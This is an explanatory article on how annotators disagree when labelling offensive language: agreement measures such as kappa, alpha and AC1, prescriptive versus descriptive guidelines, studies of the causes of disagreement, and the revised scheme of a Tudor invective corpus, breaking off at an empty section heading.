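# Annotator subjectivity in labelling offensive language: confidence ratings, revised category schemes and the quality of gold labels

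## What is a gold standard for offensive language, and how is agreement measured?

Offensive language detection is the automatic recognition of insulting, vulgar or demeaning text. Social media companies use it to find posts that break their rules, and researchers use it to trace hostility through large collections of text, from tweets about refugees to religious books of the sixteenth century. Most systems learn from thousands of texts that human annotators have sorted into categories, adjusting until their output matches the annotators' labels. The labels that a project treats as correct are its gold standard, and each one is a gold label. Researchers also hold back part of the gold standard to test the system, so bad labels can harm both its training and the accuracy of its test score. Large language models can attempt the task from a written instruction alone, but measuring how well they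 do it still requires gold labels.

The term "gold standard" slightly overstates how reliable offensive language labels are, because whether a text offends depends partly on who reads it, and careful annotators often disagree about the same post. Some projects ask annotators how sure they are of each label, some rewrite their categories over several rounds, and some make the categories coarser or finer. To judge whether any of this helps, one needs to know how gold labels are made and how researchers measure agreement.

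### Offensive, hateful, invective

Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, give the sentence "the refugees will live off our money" as a hard case. It clearly generalises and may be unfair, but they find it unclear whether it is already hate speech. The answer depends a good deal on what a project is looking for.

*An Annotated Corpus of Arabic Tweets for Hate Speech Analysis* (Zaghouani and Biswas, 2025) labels content offensive if it causes harm, insult or discomfort to individuals or groups, and the sentence about refugees would probably qualify. It treats offensive content as hate speech when the target is a specific group, which can be defined by political camp or profession as well as by religion, origin or gender. Twitter's rules of June 2016, which Ross and colleagues used as their definition, were much narrower. They prohibited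 promoting violence against people, or directly attacking or threatening them, on grounds such as race, national origin or religious affiliation. The sentence contains no threat or call to violence, and whether it is a direct attack is debatable. The same post can therefore count as hate speech in the Arabic corpus but not under Twitter's old rules.

Invective is broader than hate speech. Ellerbrock, Koch and colleagues, in *Invectivity*, proposed the term to cover vilification, naming and shaming in all periods and cultures. TU Dresden's *Invectivity*, a description of the research centre that studies the idea, defines it as all communication with the ability to "disparage, offend or exclude", including gestures, pictures and remarks that become invective only because of how third parties take them. A text needs only the potential to disparage someone, who need not belong to a protected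 group. Spliethoff, Hoeken and colleagues (2025), in *The InviTE Corpus*, used this framework to label sentences from books printed in Tudor England, where the insults mostly concern doctrine and sin. By their standard, the refugee sentence is almost certainly invective.

Projects rarely share a definition. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, surveyed 135 datasets of hate speech and related abuse in 36 languages. The datasets' creators reported no definition for 23, borrowed one for 71 and wrote their own for 41.

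### From a post to a gold label

Ross and colleagues filtered their tweets before giving them to annotators. In early 2016, they searched Twitter for German tweets with any of ten hashtags that could be used insultingly, including #RefugeesNotWelcome, and gathered 13,766 tweets. They removed replies, retweets, near-duplicates and tweets that contained only links or images. They also dropped the hashtag #Pack ("vermin" or "lowlife"), which returned many abusive tweets unrelated to refugees. Finally, they read the remaining tweets and removed those they could not understand, which left 541, about 4% of the original set.

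Keyword searches like this are the most common way to find material because offensive language is scarce. They were used for 73 of the datasets that Wang and colleagues examined. When Spliethoff and colleagues randomly sampled 1,443 Tudor sentences, split equally by year and by the author's religious denomination, only 182 contained invective.

An annotation scheme consists of the categories that annotators may assign and the rules for assigning them, usually with a definition, examples and advice on difficult cases. Zaghouani and Biswas recruited five annotators (two from Tunisia and one each from Egypt, Jordan and Qatar) because people in different countries can take the same Arabic word differently. The annotators answered practice questions for every category and met weekly to discuss difficulties, but each labelled alone. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard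 Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, make independent work a condition of measuring reliability, since people who confer will agree whether or not the instructions are good.

If three annotators label the refugee sentence and two choose "hate speech", a majority vote makes "hate speech" the gold label. The third annotator's disagreement is lost unless the project publishes the individual labels. If there are only two annotators and they disagree, there is no majority, so the project needs adjudication, either through discussion or by a further judge. In the Arabic project, a manager settled conflicts and chose the final label. When annotators named different groups as the target of an attack, however, Zaghouani and Biswas kept all of them.

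Majority voting is the most common way to combine several annotators' labels into one gold label. Wang and colleagues found it in 48 datasets, additional annotators in 27 and meetings to resolve disagreements in eight, with some projects combining methods. The creators of nine datasets discarded texts on which annotators disagreed, which leaves the hard cases out of the gold standard. The creators of 31 datasets did not report how they combined the labels.

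Researchers then use the gold labels to train and test systems. Zaghouani and Biswas used 70% of their tweets for training, 10% for validation (checking the system during development) and 20% for the final test, where their best system matched the gold label 78.6% of the time. If the refugee sentence is in a test set, a system that answers "not hate speech" is marked wrong, although one annotator in three gave the same answer.

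How much chance affects the outcome depends on how many people label each text. Wang and colleagues list 47 datasets in which every annotator labels every text, 29 in which a few members of a pool label each text, and 29 that use crowdsourcing, meaning large pools of online workers whom the researchers did not select individually. Fourteen datasets rely on a single annotator for at least some of the work, and the arrangement is unclear for 23. These groups overlap slightly. Datasets that divide texts among a pool usually assign two annotators to each text, and at most five. The largest team in which everyone labels every text has seven members.

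These figures count datasets, so they don't show what share of texts received a second label. That share varies widely between projects. Spliethoff and colleagues had a second annotator label 1,675 of their 1,975 sentences, or 85%. In the Arabic corpus, one to five annotators labelled each tweet, depending on who understood the dialect, and the agreement score comes from a sample of 500 of the 10,000 tweets.

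When a post is contested, a gold label based on only two or three annotators depends partly on who they happen to be. Suppose 60% of all potential annotators would call the refugee sentence hate speech. If three of them were drawn at random, a majority would choose that label only 65% of the time, and with seven annotators the figure would rise only to 71%.

### Kappa, and what a rare category does to it

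Raw agreement, the percentage of texts on which two annotators chose the same label, can be misleading, as Artstein and Poesio explain in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*. Two people who pick at random between two categories will agree half the time, and with three categories a third of the time, so raw agreement favours schemes with fewer categories. It is also inflated when one category is much more common than the others. If 95% of the texts belong to one of two categories and two annotators guess in those proportions, they will agree on 90.5% of the texts, so an observed agreement of 90% would be slightly worse than guessing.

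Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The numerator is the agreement annotators reached beyond chance, and the denominator is the most they could have reached beyond chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and a negative value means the annotators agreed less often than they would have by guessing.

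Suppose two annotators read the same 1,000 posts. Each marks 110 as offensive, and 60 of these are the same posts. Each therefore marks 50 that the other does not, and neither marks the remaining 840. They agree on 900 posts, or 90%. Chance agreement is the sum of the products of the two annotators' rates for each category, which is 0.11 × 0.11 for offensive plus 0.89 × 0.89 for inoffensive, or 0.804. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804), or 0.49. The right-hand column below keeps raw agreement at 90% but makes the two classes equally common.

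| | Offensive posts rare | Classes equally common |
|---|---|---|
| Posts each annotator marks offensive | 110 | 500 |
| Posts both mark offensive | 60 | 450 |
| Posts only one marks offensive | 100 | 100 |
| Posts neither marks offensive | 840 | 450 |
| Raw agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Chance agreement | 0.804 | 0.50 |
| Kappa | 0.49 | 0.80 |

The annotators disagree on 100 posts in both columns, but kappa falls from 0.80 to 0.49. This is called the kappa paradox, and some specialists regard it as a defect. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), a study of language models as judges, reports raw agreement alongside the corrected scores because a dominant label can lower the corrected scores. In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, James (2026) points to an alternative called Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently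 and is more stable on lopsided data. AC1 for the left-hand column is 0.88.

For offensive language, though, there is a good case for the lower number. In the left-hand column, one annotator marked 110 posts offensive, and the other also marked 60 of them, or 55%. In the balanced case, the overlap is 450 out of 500, or 90%. The annotators on the left agree very well about harmless posts but only about half the time about the posts the project exists to find. AC1 gives them a higher score than the balanced pair (0.88 against 0.80), which seems the wrong way round for this purpose. Real data can resemble the left-hand column. Spliethoff and colleagues report 87% raw agreement on whether a Tudor sentence contains invective, but a kappa of 0.53.

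A smaller complication is that annotators take offence at different rates, one of the effects that Di Eugenio and Glass (2004) examined in *The Kappa Statistic*. Suppose one annotator marks 60 posts and the other marks those same 60 and 100 more. Raw agreement is still 90%, but kappa rises slightly to 0.50 because it calculates chance agreement from each annotator's own marking rate. Hayes and Krippendorff object that a systematic difference between annotators should not raise a reliability score. An older coefficient, Scott's pi, pools the two annotators' rates and stays at 0.49. Fleiss' kappa, the usual choice for three or more annotators, extends Scott's method despite its name. For each text, it calculates the share of annotator pairs that agree. If three annotators split two to one on the refugee sentence, one pair out of three agrees.

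### Krippendorff's alpha and the thresholds

Krippendorff's alpha divides the disagreement observed among annotators by the disagreement expected if labels had no connection to texts, and subtracts the result from 1. For two annotators and unordered categories, it is very close to Scott's pi. It can also handle any number of annotators, texts that some annotators skipped, and ordered scales, on which small differences count less than large ones. This matters when people rate offensiveness from 1 to 6, as the participants in Ross and colleagues' study did, because a kappa for unordered categories would treat the small difference between a 5 and a 6 the same as the difference between a 1 and a 6.

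Hayes and Krippendorff give an example in which five observers rated the tone of 40 newspaper articles about a political challenger on a four-step scale from "sure loser" to "likely winner". The observers supplied only 159 of the 200 possible ratings. Alpha is 0.76 when the steps are treated as ordered but 0.48 when they are treated as unrelated categories, because most disagreements were a single step apart.

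Krippendorff recommends an alpha of at least .80, or .66 where a study can tolerate some uncertainty. Ross and colleagues report that six researchers who knew the literature on hate speech reached an alpha of .38 on the 541 German tweets, with two researchers labelling each tweet. Even a higher figure may fall between the thresholds. Hayes and Krippendorff resampled the newspaper ratings 10,000 times to estimate the uncertainty in their alpha of .76, and found about a 1% chance that the true value was below .70 and a 95% chance that it was below .80.

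Many papers describe their kappa value in words, mostly taken from a scale that the statisticians Landis and Koch published in 1977. On that scale, kappa from 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect". These boundaries are conventions with no mathematical basis, and authors apply them inconsistently. Zaghouani and Biswas describe a Fleiss' kappa of 0.8143 as "substantial" (their abstract gives 0.86), although the 1977 scale would call it "almost perfect". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a general technical handbook, repeats the rule that anything above 0.6 is acceptable, which would admit data that Krippendorff would reject. His own threshold of .80 is also a convention. It came from content analysis, the systematic coding of newspapers and broadcasts, where he had noticed that correlations between variables tend to be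 insignificant when reliability falls below .80. Training a classifier is a different use of the labels, so the threshold does not automatically apply.

The bands also don't adjust for how rare a category is. The two pairs of annotators in the table above each have 100 disagreements, but one pair's agreement would be rated "moderate" and the other's "substantial". Readers learn more from the raw agreement, the corrected score, the frequency of each label and, as James recommends, a confidence interval.

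### Disagreement as error and disagreement as finding

A low agreement score can mean that the annotators did badly or that they gave the differing opinions the researchers wanted. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two kinds of project that had long been treated as one. Under prescriptive guidelines, every annotator applies the same belief about what counts as hateful, whatever their own view. This suits a company that needs a system to enforce its content policy. Under descriptive guidelines, annotators give their own views, as in an opinion survey, which suits a researcher who wants to know how views differ.

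Under prescriptive guidelines, disagreement means that an annotator misapplied the rules or that the rules were inadequate. The project responds by correcting the label, retraining the annotator or rewriting the guidelines. Agreement is then a useful but noisy sign of quality, and reducing several labels to one makes sense because the project assumes there is a right answer. If two of our three annotators call the refugee sentence hate speech, someone should check the guidelines for a rule on generalisations about migrants and add one if there is none.

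Under descriptive guidelines, the same split is a result, showing that a third of this very small sample did not find the sentence hateful. A majority vote would discard that information. A soft label keeps it by storing the proportions, here two thirds and one third, instead of a single category (a hard label). Kappa can still be calculated, but it now measures how contested the question is and cannot be used to grade the annotators.

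Röttger and colleagues tested how much instructions affect labelling. They recruited 60 annotators in the United Kingdom through a crowdsourcing site, split them at random into three groups of 20, and asked every group to label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The descriptive group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?". The prescriptive group used detailed guidelines to decide whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. A control group got the prescriptive question with only a short definition of hate speech.

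Raw agreement was 73.9% in the descriptive group (Fleiss' kappa 0.20), 93.7% in the prescriptive group (0.78) and 72.5% in the control group (0.15). The control group, which had only a brief definition, agreed no more than the descriptive group, which relied on its own feelings. This suggests that a brief definition achieves very little and that the detail in the prescriptive guidelines raised agreement. Similarly, in an earlier survey of 56 internet users by Ross and colleagues, showing people Twitter's definition did not consistently raise alpha.

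The Röttger experiment deliberately used hard posts. All 200 came from an older corpus, where three annotators had split two to one on each post, so the low scores would probably be higher on an ordinary sample. This makes the agreement score of 0.78 more impressive, since it shows that good guidelines can get annotators to agree even on posts that had divided earlier readers.

To achieve this uniformity, somebody has to decide whose beliefs go into the guidelines, and the people affected may have no say. The rules can also grow very long. Facebook's guidelines for moderators, which a whistleblower leaked in 2021, ran to 300 pages. Even then, the rules will not cover some posts, and annotators will use their own judgement. Descriptive projects, by contrast, need dozens of annotators from the relevant population, perhaps hundreds, to get a fair picture of opinion on a single post. One toxicity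 study used 641, but for only 15 texts.

Much existing data does not clearly belong to either kind. Röttger and colleagues graded 11 English datasets of hate speech and abuse and found that four leaned descriptive, five leaned prescriptive and two could not be placed. One of those two supplied the posts for their experiment, and its creators had combined a short definition with subjective criteria such as the author's perceived intent. Users of such labels cannot tell whether a two-to-one split reflects a mistake or a sincere difference of opinion. Descriptive projects have a similar problem, because an annotator who clicked the wrong button is recorded the same way as one who was truly not offended.

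## Why do people disagree about what is offensive?

Annotators can disagree about a post for at least four reasons. One of them may be careless and, in a hurry to finish, hit the wrong key and mark "Happy birthday, Grandad!" as offensive. The text may be ambiguous. If a post reads only "Send them back", one annotator may think of migrants and another of shoes that didn't fit. People's thresholds also differ, so two annotators can agree on what "Our mayor is a clueless old fool" means but disagree on whether it is offensive. Finally, the way a project presents the question can affect the answer. An annotator who sees "hate speech" and "offensive" side by side may choose only the first for an insult to Catholics, although she would have answered yes to both if each had appeared on its own screen.

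The labels look the same in all four cases, so we can't tell the cause from the labels alone. Asking the same people again later helps. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) build a statistical model of labelling around this idea and illustrate it with imaginary annotators. If one always finds "You're being ridiculous" offensive and the other never does, their thresholds differ. If both go back and forth on "Oh, that's just perfect", the sentence is ambiguous. The model also allows for someone who considers sarcasm offensive but regularly fails to notice it. Because this mistake is consistent, it looks like an opinion.

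How much each cause matters depends partly on what counts as an error. Chew and colleagues tested their model on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, a task unrelated to offence. When they counted every departure from the consensus label as an error, the error rate varied more between texts than between annotators (standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on the model's scale). When they counted only the labels that annotators themselves later rejected, it varied a lot between annotators (1.19) and hardly at all between texts (0.05). They had four annotators, so the annotator figures are rough.

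### One definition, many readings

The six researchers who labelled the German tweets about refugees had low agreement (alpha = .38). When they discussed why, they found considerable ambiguity in the existing definitions of hate speech. They also suspected that cultural background, personal sensibilities and the wording of the question contributed to the disagreement.

Ross and colleagues then ran a survey to see whether a definition would help ordinary internet users. Each of the 56 participants judged 20 tweets in random order, answering whether the tweet was hate speech, whether Twitter should ban it, and how offensive it was on a scale from 1 to 6. A randomly assigned group of 25 saw Twitter's definition above every tweet. They called 32.6% of the tweets hate speech, against 40.3% among the 31 who did not see it, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Average offensiveness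 ratings were almost identical (3.49 and 3.42). The definition had a clear effect on banning, as people who saw it wanted to ban 32.6% of the tweets and the others only 17.6%.

In the group with the definition, the answers about hate speech and banning differed in only 18 of 500 cases. Ross and colleagues concluded that these participants had brought their own opinions into line with the definition. A simpler explanation may be that Twitter's definition listed things that users may not do, so anyone who decided that a tweet fell under it had more or less decided that Twitter should remove it. In more than half of the cases where participants without the definition saw hate speech, they did not want a ban.

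Agreement was very low with or without the definition, with alpha ranging from .18 to .29 across the three questions. But when Ross and colleagues calculated the share of each group that considered each tweet hate speech, the two sets of shares correlated at .895. If individual agreement is between .20 and .25, the standard formula for the reliability of averages predicts a correlation of about .87 to .90 between groups of this size, even if the definition has no effect on which tweets people find hateful. The share of people who objected to a tweet was therefore fairly stable even though individual answers were unreliable. Twenty tweets are a small basis for this conclusion, but annotators have also disagreed in later projects. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.50 for sorting tweets into hateful, offensive and neutral.

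### Reading the reasons off the tweet

Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023), in *Why Don't You Do It Right?*, tried to identify the cause of each disagreement from the text. They started with more than 10,000 English tweets about covid-19, the US presidential election and Black Lives Matter, each labelled as offensive or not by five crowdworkers. They selected 2,574 tweets on which the crowdworkers disagreed, and a trained linguist assigned a reason for the disagreement to each one.

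| Reason for the disagreement | What it covers | Share of tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Subjectivity | Divisive topics, swearing, threatening language | 66% |
| Ambiguity | Sarcasm, metaphor, word play, rhetorical questions, false assertions, reported speech | 20% |
| Missing information | Absent context, unfinished messages, non-standard language | 14% |
| Sloppy annotation | Plainly wrong labels | 0.5% |

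Swearing counts as subjective because people disagree about whether a swear word is still insulting. One example, "2nd wave about to be a bitch", doesn't insult anyone in particular.

The 66% should be treated with some caution because about 40% of the tweets received more than one reason, and the table counts only the one that the linguist thought most likely. A second linguist assigned reasons to 200 of the tweets, and the kappa between the two was only 0.591. The bigger problem is that neither linguist knew anything about the crowdworkers, so they could attribute a split to personal bias because the tweet dealt with a divisive topic. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, criticises treating the annotator's identity as a property of the text in this way. A careless click on a tweet about Donald Trump would therefore probably count as subjectivity, and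 only a mistake on an innocuous tweet would stand out as sloppy. The original project had also screened out poor workers, so 0.5% is probably a minimum for a well-run project.

The annotators of *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments in their conversational context, also sorted their disagreements into plain errors, cases where both answers were correct, and cases that followed from an earlier disagreement. They often had similar difficulty because the disagreements depended on one another.

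HateXplain, a corpus whose annotators highlighted the words that led to their decisions, provides more direct evidence for differing thresholds. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) looks at posts on which these annotators were divided between "hateful" and "offensive". Among pairs of annotators who chose different labels, 73.1% had highlighted substantially overlapping words, and the overlap was no smaller than among pairs who agreed. The annotators who disagreed had apparently noticed the same thing but judged it differently.

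Sandri and colleagues also examined how each type of disagreement affected a classifier based on BERT, a 2018 language model whose scores are now mainly of historical interest. After training on tweets where at least four of the five crowdworkers agreed, BERT matched the majority label on 75.7% of the disputed tweets with swearing, 65.0% of those where the linguist had inferred personal bias, and 63.7% of the sarcastic ones. BERT was biased on the tweets with swearing, scoring much higher on offensive ones (an F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, of 89) than on harmless ones (40).

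Adding 900 tweets with three-to-two splits to the training data lowered the score on tweets with missing information by about one point, raised it on ambiguous tweets by less than one point, and left it almost unchanged on subjective ones. Sandri and colleagues conclude that projects should consider the type of disagreement before they discard disputed tweets. The advice is sensible, but these small differences are weak evidence for it.

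### Asking the same person twice

If most disagreement came from settled personal standards, people would give the same answer when they saw a text again. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, tested this with German speakers fluent in English. The participants labelled 96 texts, half in each language, as hateful or not, and did so again two to eight weeks later. The results cover the 22 people who completed both rounds and correctly answered all the clear-cut questions used as attention checks.

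On average, these annotators repeated their own label 74.5% of the time (kappa 0.49). The most consistent person repeated 91.6% of their labels, and the least consistent 20%. Guessing would produce about 50%, so ordinary inattention can hardly explain the 20%. Switching a text to the other language between rounds did not make the labels less stable.

Two different annotators disagreed on 35.8% of the texts, while one annotator who labelled the same texts twice disagreed with herself on 25.5%. If everyone had the same standards and merely wavered, the two figures would be equal, so lasting differences between people account for the gap of about 10 points. The other 70% or so of the disagreement between two annotators would also appear if a single annotator labelled the texts twice. Some of that inconsistency may reflect genuine changes of mind.

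*Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with 16 Americans and several kinds of task. The offensive language task drew 50 contested tweets from the collection that Sandri and colleagues had used. Annotators repeated their own labels 74.4% of the time and matched one another's 68.3% of the time, a gap of only six points. If subjectivity means a settled personal standard, this small gap is hard to reconcile with the idea that subjectivity explains two thirds of the disagreements in that collection. The two findings are compatible if many of the tweets are close to people's thresholds for offence, where a change of mood can change the label. The percentages are imprecise, however, because they come from only 50 tweets and 16 people.

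The 2025 experiment was also designed to tell subjective texts from ambiguous ones. A text counted as subjective if people disagreed with each other but stuck to their own answers, and as ambiguous if they also changed their own answers. Of the tweets, 18% were subjective and 30% ambiguous. But when two researchers read the tweets and judged why people had disagreed, their agreement with each other was low (kappa = 0.26), and their reasons did not match the measured pattern. A search of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of computational linguistics found only 56 that reported how often annotators agreed with themselves, so few projects could attempt this comparison.

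### One screen or two

Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, kept the tweets and definitions the same and varied only the layout of the task. They randomly assigned 917 American crowdworkers to five layouts and collected three labels for each of 3,000 tweets in every layout. Annotators could mark a tweet as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither.

| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
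|---|---|---|
| Both categories on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

Annotators who saw both categories on a single screen applied each one least often. Kern and colleagues suggest that some people ticked only one box, or that seeing the categories together made them think more about the difference. The "hate speech" button came first for everyone who used that screen, so the experiment cannot separate these explanations. When annotators went through all their tweets twice, whichever question came second received fewer yes answers, perhaps because they were tired.

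The layout also affected individual gold labels. Majority votes from different layouts agreed with an alpha of .48 to .60 for hate speech and .63 to .74 for offensive language. Some of that mismatch must come from having different annotators for each layout, and the experiment did not measure how much two separate groups of three would differ when using the same layout. The overall percentages in the table are better evidence of the layout's effect because annotators were randomly assigned to layouts.

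BERT models trained on the five sets of labels varied less than the labels themselves. Their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on positive and negative cases) ranged from 77.2% to 80.2% for offensive language and from 68.1% to 70.4% for hate speech. The single-screen layout, which Kern and colleagues suspect is the most common in practice, gave the worst result for offensive language. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) uses the same tweets to look for layout effects in seven large language models.

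### How much do annotator groups explain?

Annotators' thresholds can differ widely even in a small team. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), which concerns a related task, a new annotator found stigma in 66.7% of the texts, while the two returning annotators found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. The evidence is mixed on whether such differences follow gender, race or politics. If they did, a project could recruit a balanced group.

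*How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023) reports that women marked 42.4% of a set of tweets as misogynistic hate speech and men 31.4%. The spread within each sex was larger than this gap, so many men marked more tweets than the average woman. Right-leaning workers also marked more than left-leaning ones (41.5% against 28.9%). In *ModelCitizens* (2025), by contrast, people outside the targeted group rated content about women, Black people and LGBTQ+ people as more toxic than members of those groups did.

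Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, analysed four English datasets with a model that accounts for how strict each annotator is and how offensive each text is overall. In the two datasets they could analyse whole, no demographic trait had a reliable effect by itself. Most of the effects came from features of the text, such as the number of slurs, and a few from combinations of person and text. Hateful words, for example, raised older annotators' ratings more than younger ones'. When they split the annotators of a third dataset into two random halves, only about half of the effects appeared in both.

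In the fourth dataset, the most consistent predictors of an annotator's rating were whether they were fine with seeing the comment and whether they thought it should be removed. Both questions nearly repeat the rating question, so they explain little about why people differ.

In *Are we chasing ghosts?*, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026) looked for a limit on how much disagreement any grouping of raters could explain. They used a polarisation score that is 0 when a comment's ratings form a single peak and close to 1 when they form two peaks of similar height. In a simulated example, a misogynistic comment scores 0.62 overall but only 0.10 among women and 0.37 among men, so gender explains part of the split. For each real comment, they searched for the least polarised group of three or more raters, whatever its members had in common. If even that group was polarised, no grouping of the available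 raters could account for the split.

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos found many comments with unattributable polarisation in two datasets with about five raters per comment, and none in two with 70 or more. Part of the difference is arithmetic. Suppose five people rate a comment 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5. Every possible group of three has a gap in the middle of its ratings, so the polarisation counts as unattributable. Among 70 raters, one can almost always find three who gave the same rating, which brings the polarisation score down to zero even if those three have nothing else in common. The researchers suspect that, with only about five raters, the relevant group is missing. The datasets with many raters, which consist of conversations with chatbots, were also less divisive to begin with. The unattributable share therefore mostly reflects how little one can learn from five ratings, and is not a reliable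 estimate of the share of disagreement that has no social cause.

The same study compared the polarisation inside each known group with that of random groups of the same size, to see what the known groups explain. Race had a statistically significant effect in three of the four datasets and gender in two. Scores range from −1 to 1, and every significant score was below 0.3 in absolute value except the one for transgender raters, which is based on 31 cases. The study's formula and its explanation give the sign of the score opposite meanings, so the results can show that a group matters but not in which direction. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos estimate that 20 raters per comment are enough for a reasonably reliable analysis, which is far more than most projects use.

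### What clearer rules can remove

*A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) calls disagreement reducible if it shrinks when raters get more context, expertise or time, and irreducible if it doesn't. Disagreement caused by missing information is the easiest to reduce, because a project can show annotators the whole conversation. Attention checks catch some carelessness, but annotators who passed all of them in the German and English experiment still changed a quarter of their answers.

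Better questions can also reduce disagreement. *Annotating for Hate Speech* (2020) describes a pilot for a Maltese corpus in which one group of annotators decided whether comments were hate speech using the definition in the Maltese Criminal Code. Another group used a scheme with several levels, from which the researchers derived a yes or no. Agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.54 in the first group and 0.69 in the second, with 24 annotators in all. Giving everyone the same task layout would likewise prevent differences in layout from adding to disagreement, but all annotators would then share whatever bias that layout has. Kern and colleagues found no layout that was clearly best and recommend using several.

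Prescriptive guidelines can make annotators' labels agree without changing their personal thresholds for offence. If the guidelines exclude insults to politicians, both annotators will label the post about the mayor as inoffensive, but one of them will still be offended by it.

It is also unclear whether rules can do much about people who waver over a borderline post, unless the rules happen to settle that case. Collecting more labels per text can help. In an experiment by Abercrombie and colleagues with German and English texts, individuals repeated their own answers 74.5% of the time, but the majority vote of the 22 annotators was the same in both rounds for 88.4% of the texts.

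## How did the Tudor invective corpus use confidence marks and a revised scheme?

Historians and computational linguists at Bielefeld University presented the InviTE corpus in September 2025. To deal with disagreement, they revised their categories after a first round of labelling and asked annotators to mark how sure they were that a sentence was or wasn't invective. The material is unusually difficult because nobody alive can report how a sixteenth-century reader would have taken it.

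Spliethoff and colleagues collected 1,975 sentences from books printed in England under the Tudors, between 1485 and 1603. Henry VIII broke with the Pope in the 1530s, Mary I tried to restore the Catholic church and Elizabeth I made the country Protestant again, while Catholics and Protestants attacked each other in print. Two annotators with a background in historical and political studies labelled the sentences; one labelled all of them and the other 1,675. They followed prescriptive guidelines, which gave a shared definition of invective, information about the Reformation and rules for difficult cases.

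### Judging an insult without its audience

The definition comes from the Dresden research programme on invectivity, which the historian Gerd Schwerhoff helped to develop. In the programme's concept paper, TU Dresden researchers argue that no utterance is offensive in itself, and that an utterance's effect depends on how the target and the audience respond, whatever the speaker intended.

This makes single sentences hard to label, because a sentence taken from a book from 1546 comes without the responses it provoked, and the annotators have to imagine them. The pamphlets of the period make the task harder because their writers addressed fellow believers and opponents at the same time, as Hoeken, Spliethoff and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Detecting Lexical Change of Hate Speech in Historical Data*, an earlier study by largely the same team. A phrase that sounded like plain description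 to fellow believers could be an insult to opponents.

The wording of a sentence is not a reliable guide to whether it is an insult. In one sentence in the corpus, a believer calls himself a "poore miserable and wretched creatur" before God, which disparages nobody else. Another warns against accepting every "rauenynge woulfe" who arrives with a shepherd's crook as a shepherd. The wolf was a common insult for Catholics, but the sentence could pass for advice to farmers. An annotator who doesn't know the insult may label the sentence wrongly and feel quite sure about it.

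### Categories that overlapped

The original scheme sorted invectives by the social difference they were based on: gender, status, origin, religious confession (the church a person belonged to) or other. The annotators could not apply it consistently because one insult often involved several differences. If a Protestant writer calls a Catholic nun a harlot, the insult concerns her gender, status and confession. Two annotators may understand it in the same way and still choose different categories.

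Allowing several categories per sentence would have recorded the overlap, but Spliethoff and colleagues judged this too complex because five categories can combine in 31 ways. The Dresden concept paper had already drawn attention to such overlaps, using the term intersectionality for the way discrimination by gender, class, ethnicity and age interacts.

The confession category was also too narrow. Most of the invectives were religious, but many attacked a person's sins or false beliefs rather than their church membership. The revised scheme therefore drops gender, status and origin, and divides religious invective into four kinds. It adds a separate question about whether the insult is literal or metaphorical.

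| Question | Labels and number of sentences |
|---|---|
| Is the sentence invective? | Yes 560, no 1,415 |
| Type of invective | Literal 330, metaphorical 218, uncertain 12 |
| Target: sinful behaviour | 181 |
| Target: confession | 107 |
| Target: religious belief (false or erring faith, paganism) | 100 |
| Target: political-religious misconduct, such as treason | 93 |
| Target: other (nothing religious) | 79 |
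| Confidence in the yes-or-no answer | Confident 1,860, less confident 115 |

Spliethoff and colleagues swap the totals for invective and non-invective sentences in their running text. The totals above are correct, because the team reports that its best model misjudged 96 invective sentences, or 17.1%, which is only right if there are 560 invective sentences.

The counts support the decision to subdivide religion. Of the 560 invectives, 481 have a religious target, and only 107 of those attack a confession. Under the original scheme, the other 374 would have gone into an ill-fitting category or into "other". With the new scheme, however, historians can no longer find insults aimed at women or foreigners by category.

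The new targets overlap as well. Hoeken and colleagues quote the Protestant author Thomas Bell, who wrote in 1596 that "the papistes are nothing else but flatte heretikes". Bell attacks people for both their confession and their false belief. Sinful behaviour and political-religious misconduct are both defined as acts against moral or divine law, but misconduct must also be directly associated with a political or religious conviction. That association was common in Tudor England, where the monarch headed the church for much of the period. Even the sentence that Spliethoff and colleagues chose to illustrate their scheme fits several targets. Its writer accuses the addressees of submitting to the "fylthye beast of rome", receiving an idolatrous mass and destroying countless people, but its label is confession.

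Spliethoff and colleagues describe the revised scheme as allowing coherent and reliable labelling, but they report no agreement score for the original scheme, so it is unknown whether the revision made the labels more consistent. Most of the sentences used to score the revised scheme had also been covered in the first round. That round included the 1,443 randomly chosen sentences, at least 1,143 of which are among the 1,675 that both annotators labelled. A better test would have had the two annotators apply both schemes to a fresh sample.

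### The 532 added sentences

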